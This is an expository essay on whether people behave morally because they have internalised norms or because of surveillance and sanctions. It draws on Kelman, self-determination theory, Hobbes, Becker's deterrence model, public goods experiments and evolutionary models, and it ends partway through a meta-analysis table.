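# Whether moral behaviour comes from internalised motives or from enforcement

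## What separates internalised conduct from enforced compliance

Most people keep most of their promises, usually tell the truth and leave other people's property alone. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about why. One account is that people behave well because someone may see and punish them if they do not. Another is that they have adopted the norms of the people around them and now follow them for their own reasons. The disagreement matters in practice because a parent, employer or legislator who accepts the first account will put effort into watching people, while one who accepts the second will worry more about how people come to hold their values.

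Conduct alone rarely shows whether someone has internalised a norm or is complying because of enforcement. Suppose a customer pays a bill in cash, the waiter hands back too much change, and she returns the excess. The waiter sees the same act whether she noticed a camera above the till, wants him to think well of her, knows she would feel guilty all evening, or simply believes that keeping the money is wrong.

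In *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*, Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013) arranged for customers in an Israeli restaurant to receive 10 or 40 shekels too much in change (about $3 or $12), and 128 of 192 customers kept it. Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021) repeated the experiment in two Czech restaurants with 20 or 100 crowns (about €0.80 or €4) in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, and 70% of 219 customers returned the money. Customers in both countries returned the larger sum more often, although they had more to gain by keeping it. In the Czech restaurants, 80% returned 100 crowns and 62% returned 20. Procházka and colleagues suggest that keeping a larger sum does more damage to a person's self-image. They add that fear of exposure could produce the same pattern, because a customer who pockets 100 crowns will find it harder to pretend not to have noticed, and that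 people may simply spot a larger error more easily. Every repeat customer who received 100 crowns too much returned it, compared with 71% of one-time customers, but the experiment cannot show whether repeat customers like the restaurant and feel worse about cheating it or want to be able to go back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members. Most need no written code, such as the rule against breaking promises or the rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation. A sanction is a penalty or reward that others attach to conduct, such as a fine, a frown, gossip or exclusion from the group. Surveillance is any arrangement by which others can learn what a person did, whether through a camera, an audit or a talkative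 neighbour. Compliance means doing what a norm or another person requires, whatever the motive, and enforced compliance is compliance that depends on sanctions. Internalisation is the process by which a norm first upheld by others becomes a person's own reason for acting.

### What remains when the source of influence leaves

The American social psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed telling motives apart by looking at when the conduct appears. His doctoral research had already shown that outward agreement can differ from inward acceptance. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recounts that seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their opinions and then wrote essays on the subject. Pupils with strong encouragement and an assured reward for agreeing conformed the most in their essays, but their opinions, measured separately before and after,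 changed less than those of pupils who had a freer choice. Kelman then became dissatisfied with this two-way distinction because it did not fit cases such as religious conversion, in which converts' beliefs had really changed but still depended heavily on outside support.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore distinguished three processes. In compliance, which has a narrower meaning here than above, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval from someone, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, she accepts it to keep up a relationship that forms part of how she sees herself, such as that of a loyal employee or a devoted pupil. In internalisation, she accepts it because the conduct fits her own values.

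Conduct based on what Kelman calls compliance should appear only when the influencer can observe it, directly or indirectly. Conduct based on identification should continue unobserved, but only while the relationship is on the person's mind. Internalised conduct should appear whenever the relevant values bear on the matter, even after the person who taught them has gone. Suppose a cashier gives a customer too much change. If only compliance would make her return it, she keeps it once she learns that the shop's camera is broken. If she returns extra change because she sees honesty as part of being her father's daughter, she may stop after a bitter quarrel with him. If honesty has become her own value, she returns it even to a stranger in a city she will never visit again.

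Kelman tested the scheme on Black first-year college students. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews on a question connected with the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker came across as controlling things the students needed, as attractive, as a credible authority, or, in the control condition, as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but unable to see the answers, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder of the speaker. As predicted, the powerful speaker's influence showed only under surveillance, the attractive speaker's showed whenever the students had the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's showed on all three questionnaires. This is good evidence that people can express the same opinion for different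 reasons. It is weaker evidence about morality, because the students did not have to resist temptation or give anything up when they answered.

### Degrees of making a norm one's own

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes degrees of internalisation. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes internalisation as an active process in which people try to turn outside demands into values they endorse. The process can stop partway, and the theory has a name for each stopping point. *Why being morally virtuous enhances well-being* (Arvanitis and Stichter, 2022) illustrates these points with an employee who discovers a colleague's fraud and reports it. The table adapts that example.

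| Type of regulation | What moves the person | Why the employee reports the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| External | Rewards and punishments that others control | The company punishes staff who stay silent |
| Introjected | Pride, guilt or shame | She would feel guilty if she kept quiet, though she does not fully accept that she ought to speak |
| Identified | A value that she accepts | She thinks reporting fraud is right, but has not squared this with her loyalty to colleagues |
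| Integrated | A value in harmony with her other values | Reporting fits everything else she stands for |
| Intrinsic | Enjoyment of the activity itself | She relishes the challenge of exposing a fraudster |

External and introjected regulation make up controlled motivation, in which a person acts under pressure. Identified regulation, integrated regulation and intrinsic motivation make up autonomous motivation. Deci and Ryan expect externally regulated conduct to fade once the rewards and punishments stop. They expect introjected conduct to last longer but remain unstable, and conduct based on an accepted value to persist more reliably.

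The bottom row of the table fits morality badly. Ryan and Connell (1989), in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, left enjoyment off their list of reasons children might give for good behaviour, because it made no sense to say that a child refrains from hitting for fun. Arvanitis and Stichter add that moral conduct often means resisting temptation, which people do for the sake of something beyond the activity. On this theory, the most fully moral motive is integrated but still counts as "extrinsic". Feldman (2025), in *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, notes that legal scholars treat morality, fairness and legitimacy as intrinsic motives, although these may not meet the definition used by psychologists such as Deci and Ryan.

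### Guilt, shame and a watching god

The two schemes classify guilt differently. A customer who returns the money only to avoid feeling guilty would do so even if nobody were watching, so by Kelman's surveillance test she has moved beyond compliance. Self-determination theory still classes her motive as controlled. Ryan and Connell justify this by distinguishing the person, whom others can see, from the self, the centre from which someone experiences an action as her own. Guilt arises inside the person but can press on the self much as an outside demand would, so the customer feels that she must return the money, not that she wants to.

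The wish for approval is harder to classify. Kelman treats it as compliance, along with reward and punishment, while Ryan and Connell class "because I want people to like me" as introjection, along with guilt and shame. So the customer who wants the waiter's good opinion has internalised something under Ryan and Connell's scheme but nothing under Kelman's. Shame is also hard to classify, because it may need a real audience or only an imagined one. Aristotle grouped it with external pressures. *Moral self-determination* (Curren and Ryan, 2020) explains that he denied true courage to the soldier who stands his ground to avoid reproach or shame, just as he denied it to the soldier who fears penalties. Curren and Ryan suggest that both fall short because they do not act for the sake of the people and the city they are defending.

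Guilt can, however, accompany full internalisation, since anyone who sincerely thinks theft wrong will feel guilty after stealing. Whether she has fully internalised the rule depends on whether she acts to avoid guilt or merely feels it because of what she believes. An observer will struggle to tell which is true, and she may too.

Belief in a watching god makes internalised conduct even harder to distinguish from enforced compliance. A believer alone with the excess change thinks she is being watched, although an experimenter would classify her as unobserved. If she fears divine punishment, her motive has the structure of external regulation, because someone else controls the sanction. Yet she carries the belief everywhere, and no employer or policeman has to maintain it. She may also obey out of devotion, which resembles Kelman's identification, or because she agrees with the commandment,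 so her belief that God is watching is not enough to establish her motive.

### Inferring a motive from conduct

All these distinctions rest on a counterfactual test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if someone follows a norm merely as a means to some further end, removing the reward, punishment or social expectation should end the conduct. Only such a change can help separate the motives, because, as Feldman observes, people often comply for several reasons at once, which makes the dominant one hard to identify. For example, while the camera is running, a customer who would have returned the money anyway looks the same as one who returns it only because of the camera.

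Neither result of the test is conclusive. If the conduct stops when enforcement does, then enforcement was necessary in that setting, but the person may still hold the norm and have let something outweigh it. In the encyclopedia's example, a diner feels the pull of the norm of leaving a 20% tip but, out of self-interest, leaves nothing. Kelman also allows that internalised conduct can lose out to competing values and to the demands of a situation. If the conduct continues, then that sanction was not necessary, but guilt, habit or fear of some other observer could be sustaining it. Feldman proposes calling compliance internalised when it occurs without monitoring. That definition suits a regulator deciding whether inspections can stop, but it is too broad as an account of motive, because it includes people who comply from guilt, habit or fear of God as well as those who are convinced of the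 norm.

Researchers have five main ways to help distinguish internalised conduct from enforced compliance. The first is to remove the sanction, for example by abolishing a fine, and see whether conduct changes. This isolates the effect of the penalty, but people may still care about who sees them, and may take the abolition as a hint that the norm no longer matters. The second is to remove the observer, as anonymous experiments do. This removes the prospect of approval as well as punishment, provided participants believe the promise of anonymity, but conscience and belief in God can still influence them.

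Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Ryan and Connell asked pupils why they would keep a promise to a friend, or not hit someone when angry, and had them rate possible answers on a four-point scale. In every sample (972 pupils in all), pupils agreed most strongly with the answers that expressed their own values, but pupils who wanted to look good would have answered the same way. Ryan and Connell distinguish the reasons people endorse from the real causes of their behaviour, and warn that reports of guilt and anxiety are especially prone to bias. Krettenauer and Victor (2017), in *Why Be Moral?*, interviewed 252 people aged 14 to 65 and found that external motives became less common with age and internal ones more common, most markedly in adolescence and early adulthood. This could reflect gradual internalisation or a growing skill at giving respectable reasons.

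Studies that follow the same children over several years show what came first. The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, for instance, distinguishes toddlers' eager compliance from half-hearted compliance that lasts only while a parent keeps control, and looks at how each relates to later conduct. In such studies, though, an easy temperament might produce both the early eagerness and the later good behaviour.

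Experiments that alter people's motives come closest to showing whether motives affect behaviour. Kelman did this by changing the speaker in his recordings. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) gave people an uninteresting task and varied whether they heard a reason for doing it, an acknowledgement that it was dull, and language that stressed choice over control. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a later difference in behaviour to the treatment, though not necessarily to the motive they meant to change. A dull laboratory task also has no victim, so it gives only indirect evidence about honesty or kindness.

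"Internal" motives also differ in kind. Curren and Ryan discuss a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker in which Smith visits you in hospital and you discover that he came out of duty, not friendship. Nobody forced him, but he seems not to value you. Similarly, the restaurant customer might return the money because a rule forbids keeping it, or because she does not want the waiter to have to make up the shortfall. Her concern for the waiter may never have begun as anyone else's norm, so enforcement and internalisation are not the only possibilities.

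There are four competing positions. Defenders of enforcement hold that sanctions and the risk of detection sustain most good conduct, and they expect the customer to become less honest when the camera is removed. Defenders of internalisation hold that upbringing and social life turn outside norms into personal reasons, which still guide people when nobody is looking. A third group thinks that children care about others before anyone has trained or threatened them into it, and that the customer may just be thinking of the waiter. The fourth position is that conduct depends on social expectations and self-image, so the customer returns the money if she believes that others do so and think she should, and if keeping it would make it hard to keep seeing herself as honest.

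## The case that enforcement keeps people moral

Defenders of enforcement need only think that most people could gain something by cheating and would cheat far more often if nothing deterred them, which doesn't require believing that people are wicked. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents the argument to Socrates as the common opinion, not his own. He says that people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and would least like to be wronged with no means of retaliating. Most people are not strong enough to wrong others without being wronged themselves, so they agree on laws that forbid everyone to do wrong, and they call obedience to those laws justice.

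Glaucon supports this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who found a gold ring that made him invisible when he turned its setting towards his palm. He used it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man who each had such a ring would behave the same way, taking whatever they liked. He also thinks the admiration people show for honesty is insincere. They would praise an owner who never misused the ring, but only because they feared becoming victims themselves, and privately they would think him an idiot.

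Glaucon merely asserts what the ring's owner would do, and the ring offers far more than ordinary privacy does. A man who would murder for a kingdom at no risk might still hand back ten shekels to a waiter who had miscounted. Glaucon makes a stronger point when he says that the way to recognise a truly just man is to give him a lifelong reputation for injustice. A good reputation brings a man honours and rewards, so an observer cannot know whether he cares about justice or the rewards.

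Thomas Hobbes gave the argument a political form in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 15, he defines injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. He says covenants bind only where some power can threaten a punishment greater than the gain from breaking them. He imagines a "Foole" who accepts that people call such breaches unjust, but asks why he should keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it, especially if the gain would put him beyond other people's power.

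Hobbes limits his reply to the Foole to cases in which the other party has already done his part or a government can enforce the agreement. In those cases, he says, breaking faith is unwise even when it happens to succeed, because we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. Nobody can survive alone among enemies, so everyone needs allies, and a man who thinks he may deceive his allies will keep them only if they misjudge him. The Foole may profit from their mistake, but he cannot reasonably rely on it for his survival. The argument works well against betrayals that others will probably discover and that would ruin the traitor, but it is weak against small cheats in private and fails against the owner of Gyges's ring, who can foresee that nobody will find out.

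Hobbes allows that some people keep their promises because they scorn to live by fraud. He thinks such people are rare, and he denies that avoiding wrongdoing out of fear makes a man just. The enforcement view can therefore hold even if a few people would act justly while wearing the ring of Gyges, as long as a society cannot depend on them.

### The price of an offence

Hobbes weighs the punishment against the gain, but he does not say how to count a punishment that may never come. The economist Gary Becker put a probability on it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources in other ways. Let Y be his income from the offence, p his probability of conviction, f the monetary equivalent of the punishment and U the utility he gets from a given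 income. His expected utility is then

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For someone who is indifferent to risk and has nothing better to do, the rule is simply that he offends when Y is greater than p × f. For example, a passenger can save a €3 fare by travelling without a ticket, but must pay a €60 fine if an inspector catches him. If inspectors catch one fare dodger in 25, the expected fine is €2.40 and he dodges the fare. If they catch one in 15, the expected fine is €4 and he buys a ticket. Raising the fine to €100 while still catching one in 25 would also make the expected fine €4.

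This passenger does not mind whether the transport company changes the fine or the inspections, but Becker shows that people who dislike risk respond more to a given percentage rise in the punishment than to the same percentage rise in its probability, and that people who enjoy risk do the reverse. Judges had long said that certainty deters more than severity. Becker reports that Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared rates of seven felonies across American states in the 1960s, found fewer offences where conviction was more likely or punishment was heavier, and that the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. He inferred that offenders enjoy risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. Criminologists have since mostly agreed that certainty deters more, but a simpler explanation is that someone deciding whether to steal tonight may care a good deal about arrest and very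 little about whether the sentence would be five years or eight.

Comparisons between states are weak evidence of deterrence. Where crime is high, overstretched police may convict a smaller share of offenders, so a low conviction rate may be a result of high crime rather than its cause. Prison also reduces crime by keeping offenders off the streets, as Becker notes, whether or not anyone is afraid of being punished.

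A larger problem is that research of this kind measures how offending changes when the risk of punishment changes. It could find a strong effect even if most people never considered stealing. Becker's own formula allows for such people. His Y includes "psychic" income, and he lists law-abidingness, which education might increase, among the things that reduce crime. Someone who would feel wretched after stealing has a negative Y and will obey even when p is zero. The formula therefore fits honest people as well as frightened ones, and defenders of enforcement still have to show that p and f are what make most people obey.

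### Reputation as a sanction

The police don't enforce most promises, but people remember who broke them. Suppose a mechanic charges €200 for a repair he never did. If there is a one in ten chance that his victim tells others, and he would then lose €5,000 of business, his expected loss is €500. This is more than the €200 he gains by cheating, so he does better to be honest even if no court is involved.

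Otto (2026), in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, distinguishes three threats of this sort. In direct reciprocity, the victim stops dealing with the cheat. In indirect reciprocity, people he has never cheated refuse to deal with him because of what they have heard about him. In revenge, the victim makes him suffer. Societies rely on these threats to different degrees. Chinese clans historically collectively shut cheats out, while the Pashtun moral code demands violent retaliation.

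Indirect reciprocity is the strongest support for the enforcement view because it applies even to dealings that will never recur. The restaurant customer may not expect to see the waiter again, but someone at the next table may know her employer. But the threat works only if somebody takes the trouble to pass the story on, and everyone would rather leave that to somebody else, which Otto calls the second-order cooperation problem. *Social sanctions in response to injunctive norm violations* (Douglas, Holley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that bystanders are less likely to rebuke a wrongdoer when others are present, fear retaliation, and overestimate their own willingness to speak up. The threat can still be powerful. Professional athletes report that bad press and the hostility of other players deter them from blood doping more than the legal penalties do.

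Otto tested his account on 128 preindustrial societies and 272 present-day regions. He links revenge to beliefs about honour, and punishment through reputation to moralities that confine duties to one's own group. If he is correct, the sanctions people use depend partly on what they already think is right, so it is hard to treat sanctions as the foundation of the rest of morality.

### Public goods games with punishment

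In a laboratory, economists can switch punishment on and off. Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into anonymous groups of four in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. This working paper became a well-known article in 2000. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 32 tokens. If nobody contributed, each kept 20. A single free rider among three full contributors earned 44, while the contributors earned 24 each.

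The students played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version with punishment. In that version, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign one another up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round and cost the punisher money, from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together, while the experimenters reshuffled the others every round. If all the students had cared only about money, nobody would have paid to punish, the threat of punishment would have had no effect, and nobody would have contributed in either version.

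| Mean contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of the students contributed everything in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the final round without it. When the rounds with punishment came second, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had used it. The students had reason to be wary, because in fixed groups someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to wipe out about two-thirds of the round's earnings. Fudenberg and Pathak, in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, likewise conclude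 that fear of punishment can raise contributions as much as punishment itself.

This is the best evidence that enforcement works, because the same people behaved so differently with and without it. But they did not start out selfish. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve similar experiments without punishment, in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the endowment, although 73% of participants gave nothing in the final round. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to "imperfect conditional cooperation", meaning that many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others.

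The punishers' behaviour is even harder for the enforcement view to explain. In reshuffled groups, the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05%, so a student who paid to punish a free rider could expect almost no benefit from his better behaviour later. Nobody forced students to punish, yet the threat that they would do so kept selfish players cooperating. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger.

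Punishers also don't always target free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, keeping the groups fixed and letting a student spend one token to take three from someone else. In every city, some students punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Revenge seems to be one reason, since students who had just been punished generally spent more on punishing high contributors in the next round. In Melbourne, the chance to punish raised the mean contribution from 4.9 tokens to 14.1. In Athens, the mean was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it, and in five of the 16 cities punishment made no significant difference.

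Students punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The power to punish seems to support cooperation only where the people who hold it broadly agree on who deserves punishment. A follower of Hobbes could reply that this is why a state should do the punishing, and Herrmann and colleagues also see their results as a reason to take punishment out of private hands. With only 16 groups of students, however, it is hard to separate the effect of good courts from that of shared norms.

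### Honesty in private

Defenders of enforcement also have to explain the customer who returns the money when nobody would ever know. They can start from Becker's remark that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. Working out the odds of detection every time is tiresome, and a mistake can have serious consequences. Someone who spends most of her life among people who would notice is better off adopting a rule such as "give back what isn't mine" and following it without thinking. Once the rule is a habit, she will follow it even when it no longer benefits her.

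She may also overestimate the risk of being caught. A passenger who thinks inspectors catch one fare dodger in ten, when they catch one in 25, expects an average fine of €6 per trip and buys the €3 ticket. Some biologists and evolutionary psychologists suggest that the same error began with early humans, who lived in small groups where people kept meeting and news travelled. On this view, their descendants treat even a stranger as someone who might hold a grudge or spread a story.

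Explanations like these let a defender attribute almost any private honesty to past surveillance. They can still be tested, because if they are right, honesty should fade as people learn that nobody is checking, especially when being honest means giving something up. Fehr and Gächter's results fit this prediction, since students who had played ten rounds under the threat of punishment contributed much less as soon as the threat was removed. However, an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about the effects of a whole childhood. The restaurant experiments fit less well, unless customers returned the larger sum more often because they feared exposure.

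*Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) examined whether people weigh consequences at all when they face a rule. Online participants made a choice that affected another person's payment, and could find out for free what the effect would be. Some received no guidance, while the experimenters gave others a norm that prescribed either a choice that benefited them or one that meant a sacrifice. Most followed the norm in both cases, and participants with a norm were less interested in finding out how their choice would affect the other person. They seem to have treated the norm as settling the matter. A defender of enforcement can call this another rule of thumb, "do what the person in charge asks", which people learn where disobedience is punished. But by then the threat of punishment no longer motivates them. This differs only narrowly from internalisation, in that a mere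 habit, unlike a value, should weaken once people realise that following the rule no longer protects them from anything.

Tax compliance is a test of the enforcement view. Suppose a plumber can save €300 in tax by hiding €1,000 of cash income. The authority audits 2% of returns, and an audit would cost him the €300 plus a €300 penalty, so his expected loss is €12. By Becker's rule, he should hide the money unless the chance of an audit is at least 50%. Real tax authorities audit only a small share of individual returns, yet most people in rich countries declare most of their income.

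Third-party reporting explains much of this. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the authority, so an employee who left out her salary would almost certainly be in trouble, whatever the audit rate. Evasion is concentrated in cash and self-employment income, which nobody else reports, as a defender of enforcement would expect. But enforcement doesn't easily explain why people declare some of their cash income anyway. If only fear makes a plumber declare his, he must either be extraordinarily afraid of a small risk or overestimate the chance of an audit 25-fold. Taxpayers can also respond to things other than fear. Hoeft and colleagues mention an experiment in which compliance rose when the experimenter simply asked for it. Overestimation is an even less likely explanation where people know that nobody will enforce the rule, as with a church tax that the church does not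 pursue or parking fines that diplomats can ignore.

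## The case that outside norms become a person's own motives

Defenders of internalisation think that growing up in a society changes what people want, so that most adults have their own reasons for keeping promises and paying what they owe. They can accept that punishment works, but they doubt that it explains why people pay a church tax that the church does not enforce, or why students in a laboratory spent their own money punishing strangers.

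The French sociologist Émile Durkheim came to this view gradually. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he treated social rules as outside forces that coerce the individual. In later lectures on moral education, he said that morality requires discipline and attachment to a group, but also autonomy, by which he meant following a rule because one understands the reasons for it. Dennis Wrong (1961), in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology*, explains that the American sociologist Talcott Parsons credited the later Durkheim with seeing that rules help form people's goals as well as limit how they pursue them.

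Sigmund Freud thought that young children take their parents' prohibitions into their own minds. These prohibitions form the superego, the part of the mind that watches for forbidden wishes and punishes them with guilt. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he compared it to a garrison in a conquered city. Parsons borrowed the superego but made it less hostile. In his account, children take in the shared values of their culture along with their parents' prohibitions, and a society holds together because its members come to want what their roles require.

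### Wrong's objection

Dennis Wrong thought sociologists had answered Hobbes's question of how people become amenable to social control so completely that nobody could see why Hobbes had asked it. A thoughtful ant would never wonder how order in an anthill is possible, because it could not imagine anything else, but people do wonder about order in their own societies. If norms shaped all people's wishes, it would be hard to explain violence, revolution or the ordinary feeling of being forced by society to do something.

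Wrong blamed a misreading of Freud. When Freud's followers say that someone has internalised a norm, they mean that he will feel guilty if he breaks it, not that he will necessarily keep it. Sociologists had kept the superego but dropped the id, the unruly drives that it struggles to control, so "internalised" came to mean little more than "learned and obeyed". They had also overlooked Freud's opinion that many people, perhaps most, never acquire much of a conscience and will do wrong whenever they are sure that no authority will find out. Glaucon makes a similar point with the ring of Gyges. Wrong concluded that people are social but never fully socialised.

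Parsons replied in 1962 that internalised values give people independence from social pressure. An accountant who has made honesty her own value can refuse when her colleagues urge her to falsify the books, while one with no values of her own has little basis for resisting. This is a good answer to the claim that internalisation turns people into conformists, but it does not address Wrong's complaint that sociologists had overestimated how much people internalise. Later psychologists and modellers have mostly conceded that point and treated internalisation as a matter of degree.

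If internalising a norm guarantees only guilt, as in Wrong's reading of Freud, then finding that people feel bad after cheating does not show that conscience stops many people from cheating.

### How a rule becomes a reason

*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* cites the sociologist John Finley Scott's remark that internalisation is a metaphor, in which something moves from outside the mind to inside it. Psychologists have tried to replace the metaphor with an account of what happens when, for example, a boy keeps the extra change a waitress gave him by mistake.

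Suppose a mother tells her son that a waitress will have to use her own wages to cover a shortfall he caused. Psychologists call this induction, or discipline by explaining how an act affected someone else. Martin Hoffman's *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) starts from the fact that children often feel distress when they see others in distress. The mother's explanation directs this feeling towards the waitress and shows the boy that he caused the harm. Hoffman calls the resulting emotion empathic guilt. After many such episodes, the boy connects harming people with feeling guilty and making amends, and he begins to feel guilty when he merely thinks of the act, early enough to stop him. Because he was attending to the waitress and not to his mother, he later remembers the reason but forgets who gave it, so the rule seems to be his own. Hoffman thinks the mother must apply some pressure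 or the boy will not listen, but too much will leave him too frightened or angry to think about the waitress.

Hoffman's theory relies on a concern for others that discipline did not create. If a boy feels nothing for other people, his mother can explain the waitress's loss to him, but the explanation won't give him a motive to act on it. The theory is therefore more compatible than it may seem with the view that children care about others from early on.

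In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow (1994) argued that no method of discipline works equally well with every child and every misdeed, because the result depends on how the child interprets and responds to it. The child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Suppose a boy keeps money that belongs to someone else. If his father shouts, "What will people think of us?", the boy may accept a message his father didn't intend, that he should take care not to be noticed. Or he may understand that he should not keep other people's money but reject the rule because his father boasts of cheating on his taxes. Grusec and Goodnow thought that clear, consistent messages help with perception, while acceptance depends more on whether the child finds the discipline fair, wants to please the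 parent and feels that he has worked the value out for himself.

Self-determination theory explains the acceptance of norms through three psychological needs: autonomy, the sense that one endorses what one is doing; competence, the sense that one can do it well; and relatedness, the sense of being connected to other people. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) describes these needs as essential to healthy motivation. A girl will take up the norms of people she feels close to if she can understand and manage what the norms require. She may still reach only introjection, in which she obeys to avoid guilt or shame. To make a norm her own, she also needs the freedom to ask what it is for and to decide that she agrees with it.

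None of these mechanisms guarantees that people will internalise good norms. A boy can grow up sincerely believing that he must avenge insults to his family. Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues reply in *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature* that most social norms favour helping over harming. They add that people who harm others tend to suffer for it and to blame outside pressure, which suggests that they have not fully adopted the values behind the act. But people also blame outside pressure when they want an excuse, and the boy who believes in revenge may not feel that he needs an excuse.

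### How valuing norms could evolve

Someone who secretly returns money ends up poorer than someone who keeps it. Natural selection should therefore remove any tendency to internalise norms, or value them for their own sake, unless it brings a compensating advantage. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) used computer simulations to look for such an advantage. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) replicated their model with a wider range of norms.

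In Kido and Takezawa's version, people live in groups of 16 and take part in 40 rounds of a joint project. From time to time, each person reconsiders whether to contribute (x is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't) and whether to punish those who don't (y is 1 or 0). Contributing and punishing both cost him something. He also inherits a number α, between 0 and 1, for how much he values the group's norm in itself. If π is his material payoff, he chooses x and y to maximise

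U = (1 − α)π + α(vx + wy),

where v is the value that the norm places on contributing and w is the value that it places on punishing. Someone with an α of 0 cares only about his payoff, and someone with an α of 1 follows the norm whatever it costs him.

Suppose that a person loses 0.3 by contributing and 0.1 by punishing, and that v and w are both 0.5. If nobody else is punishing, he will contribute only if 0.5α is greater than 0.3(1 − α), so α must be above 0.375. He will punish free riders if 0.5α is greater than 0.1(1 − α), which requires an α above only about 0.17. A fairly weak attachment to the norm can therefore lead someone to punish. If two punishers each take 0.2 from every free rider, even a person with an α of 0 will contribute, because he would lose 0.4 by free riding and loses only 0.3 by contributing.

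Selection acts on α in two ways. Within a group, people with higher payoffs have more offspring, which always favours a lower α, because following the norm reduces a person's payoff and less committed members follow it less. But groups whose members contribute more are more likely to survive and multiply, which can favour a higher α. After each generation, half of each group's members move to other groups.

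Kido and Takezawa ran a simulation for 30,000 generations in which everyone began with almost no internalisation, measured by an α of 0.05 or less. When the norm valued punishing enough relative to contributing, the average α rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, and over 80% of people contributed. When the norm valued contributing at 1 and punishing at 0.5, only about 3% contributed. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploit people who have internalised a norm of cooperation. Gavrilets and Richerson had also found that promoting contributions alone was ineffective.

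The simulated people also differed from one another. Gavrilets and Richerson usually found moderate levels of internalisation, but sometimes also a few "oversocialized" individuals, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and "undersocialized" ones, who ignored norms completely. In Kido and Takezawa's cooperative societies, some people had strongly internalised the norm of punishing, while the rest were selfish and contributed to avoid punishment. That would help to explain why Fehr and Gächter's students paid to punish people they would probably never meet again. If the model is right, many people cooperate because they fear punishment, but those who punish them do so because they have internalised the norm of punishing.

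In this model, though, punishers catch every free rider, so it does not cover the customer who could keep the money without being seen. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) presents a model in which many acts go unobserved and some people internalise whatever most of their group does. The internalisers remained a minority but raised cooperation among everyone else.

Other explanations rely less on competition between groups. Gintis (2004) argues that most of the norms people internalise benefit them personally, so selection favours a general capacity to internalise norms, and altruistic norms "hitchhike" on that capacity. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, mention that people with internalised norms benefit by spending less effort on working out what to do. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* explains internalisation through the choice of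 partners. Where survival depends on sharing food, people do better with partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. Being such a person is therefore an advantage, as long as others can tell. They can't see motives directly, so they have to judge by signals that are hard to fake.

This modelling shows that internalisation could have evolved, but not that it did. Kido and Takezawa also keep the norm fixed and assume that it never encourages selfishness, so they cannot explain where norms come from or why people internalise harmful ones.

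### Autonomy, control and conduct

Self-determination theory predicts that people who feel free and act on their own values will treat others better than people who feel controlled. Donald and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 167 studies from 139 reports, with 75,546 participants. They counted three things as experiences of autonomy: receiving support for one's autonomy, feeling autonomous, and having autonomous motives.

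| Link | Reports | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and prosocial outcomes | 74 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Control and antisocial outcomes | 54 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
| Autonomy and antisocial outcomes | 69 | −0.08 | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| Control and prosocial outcomes | 40 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
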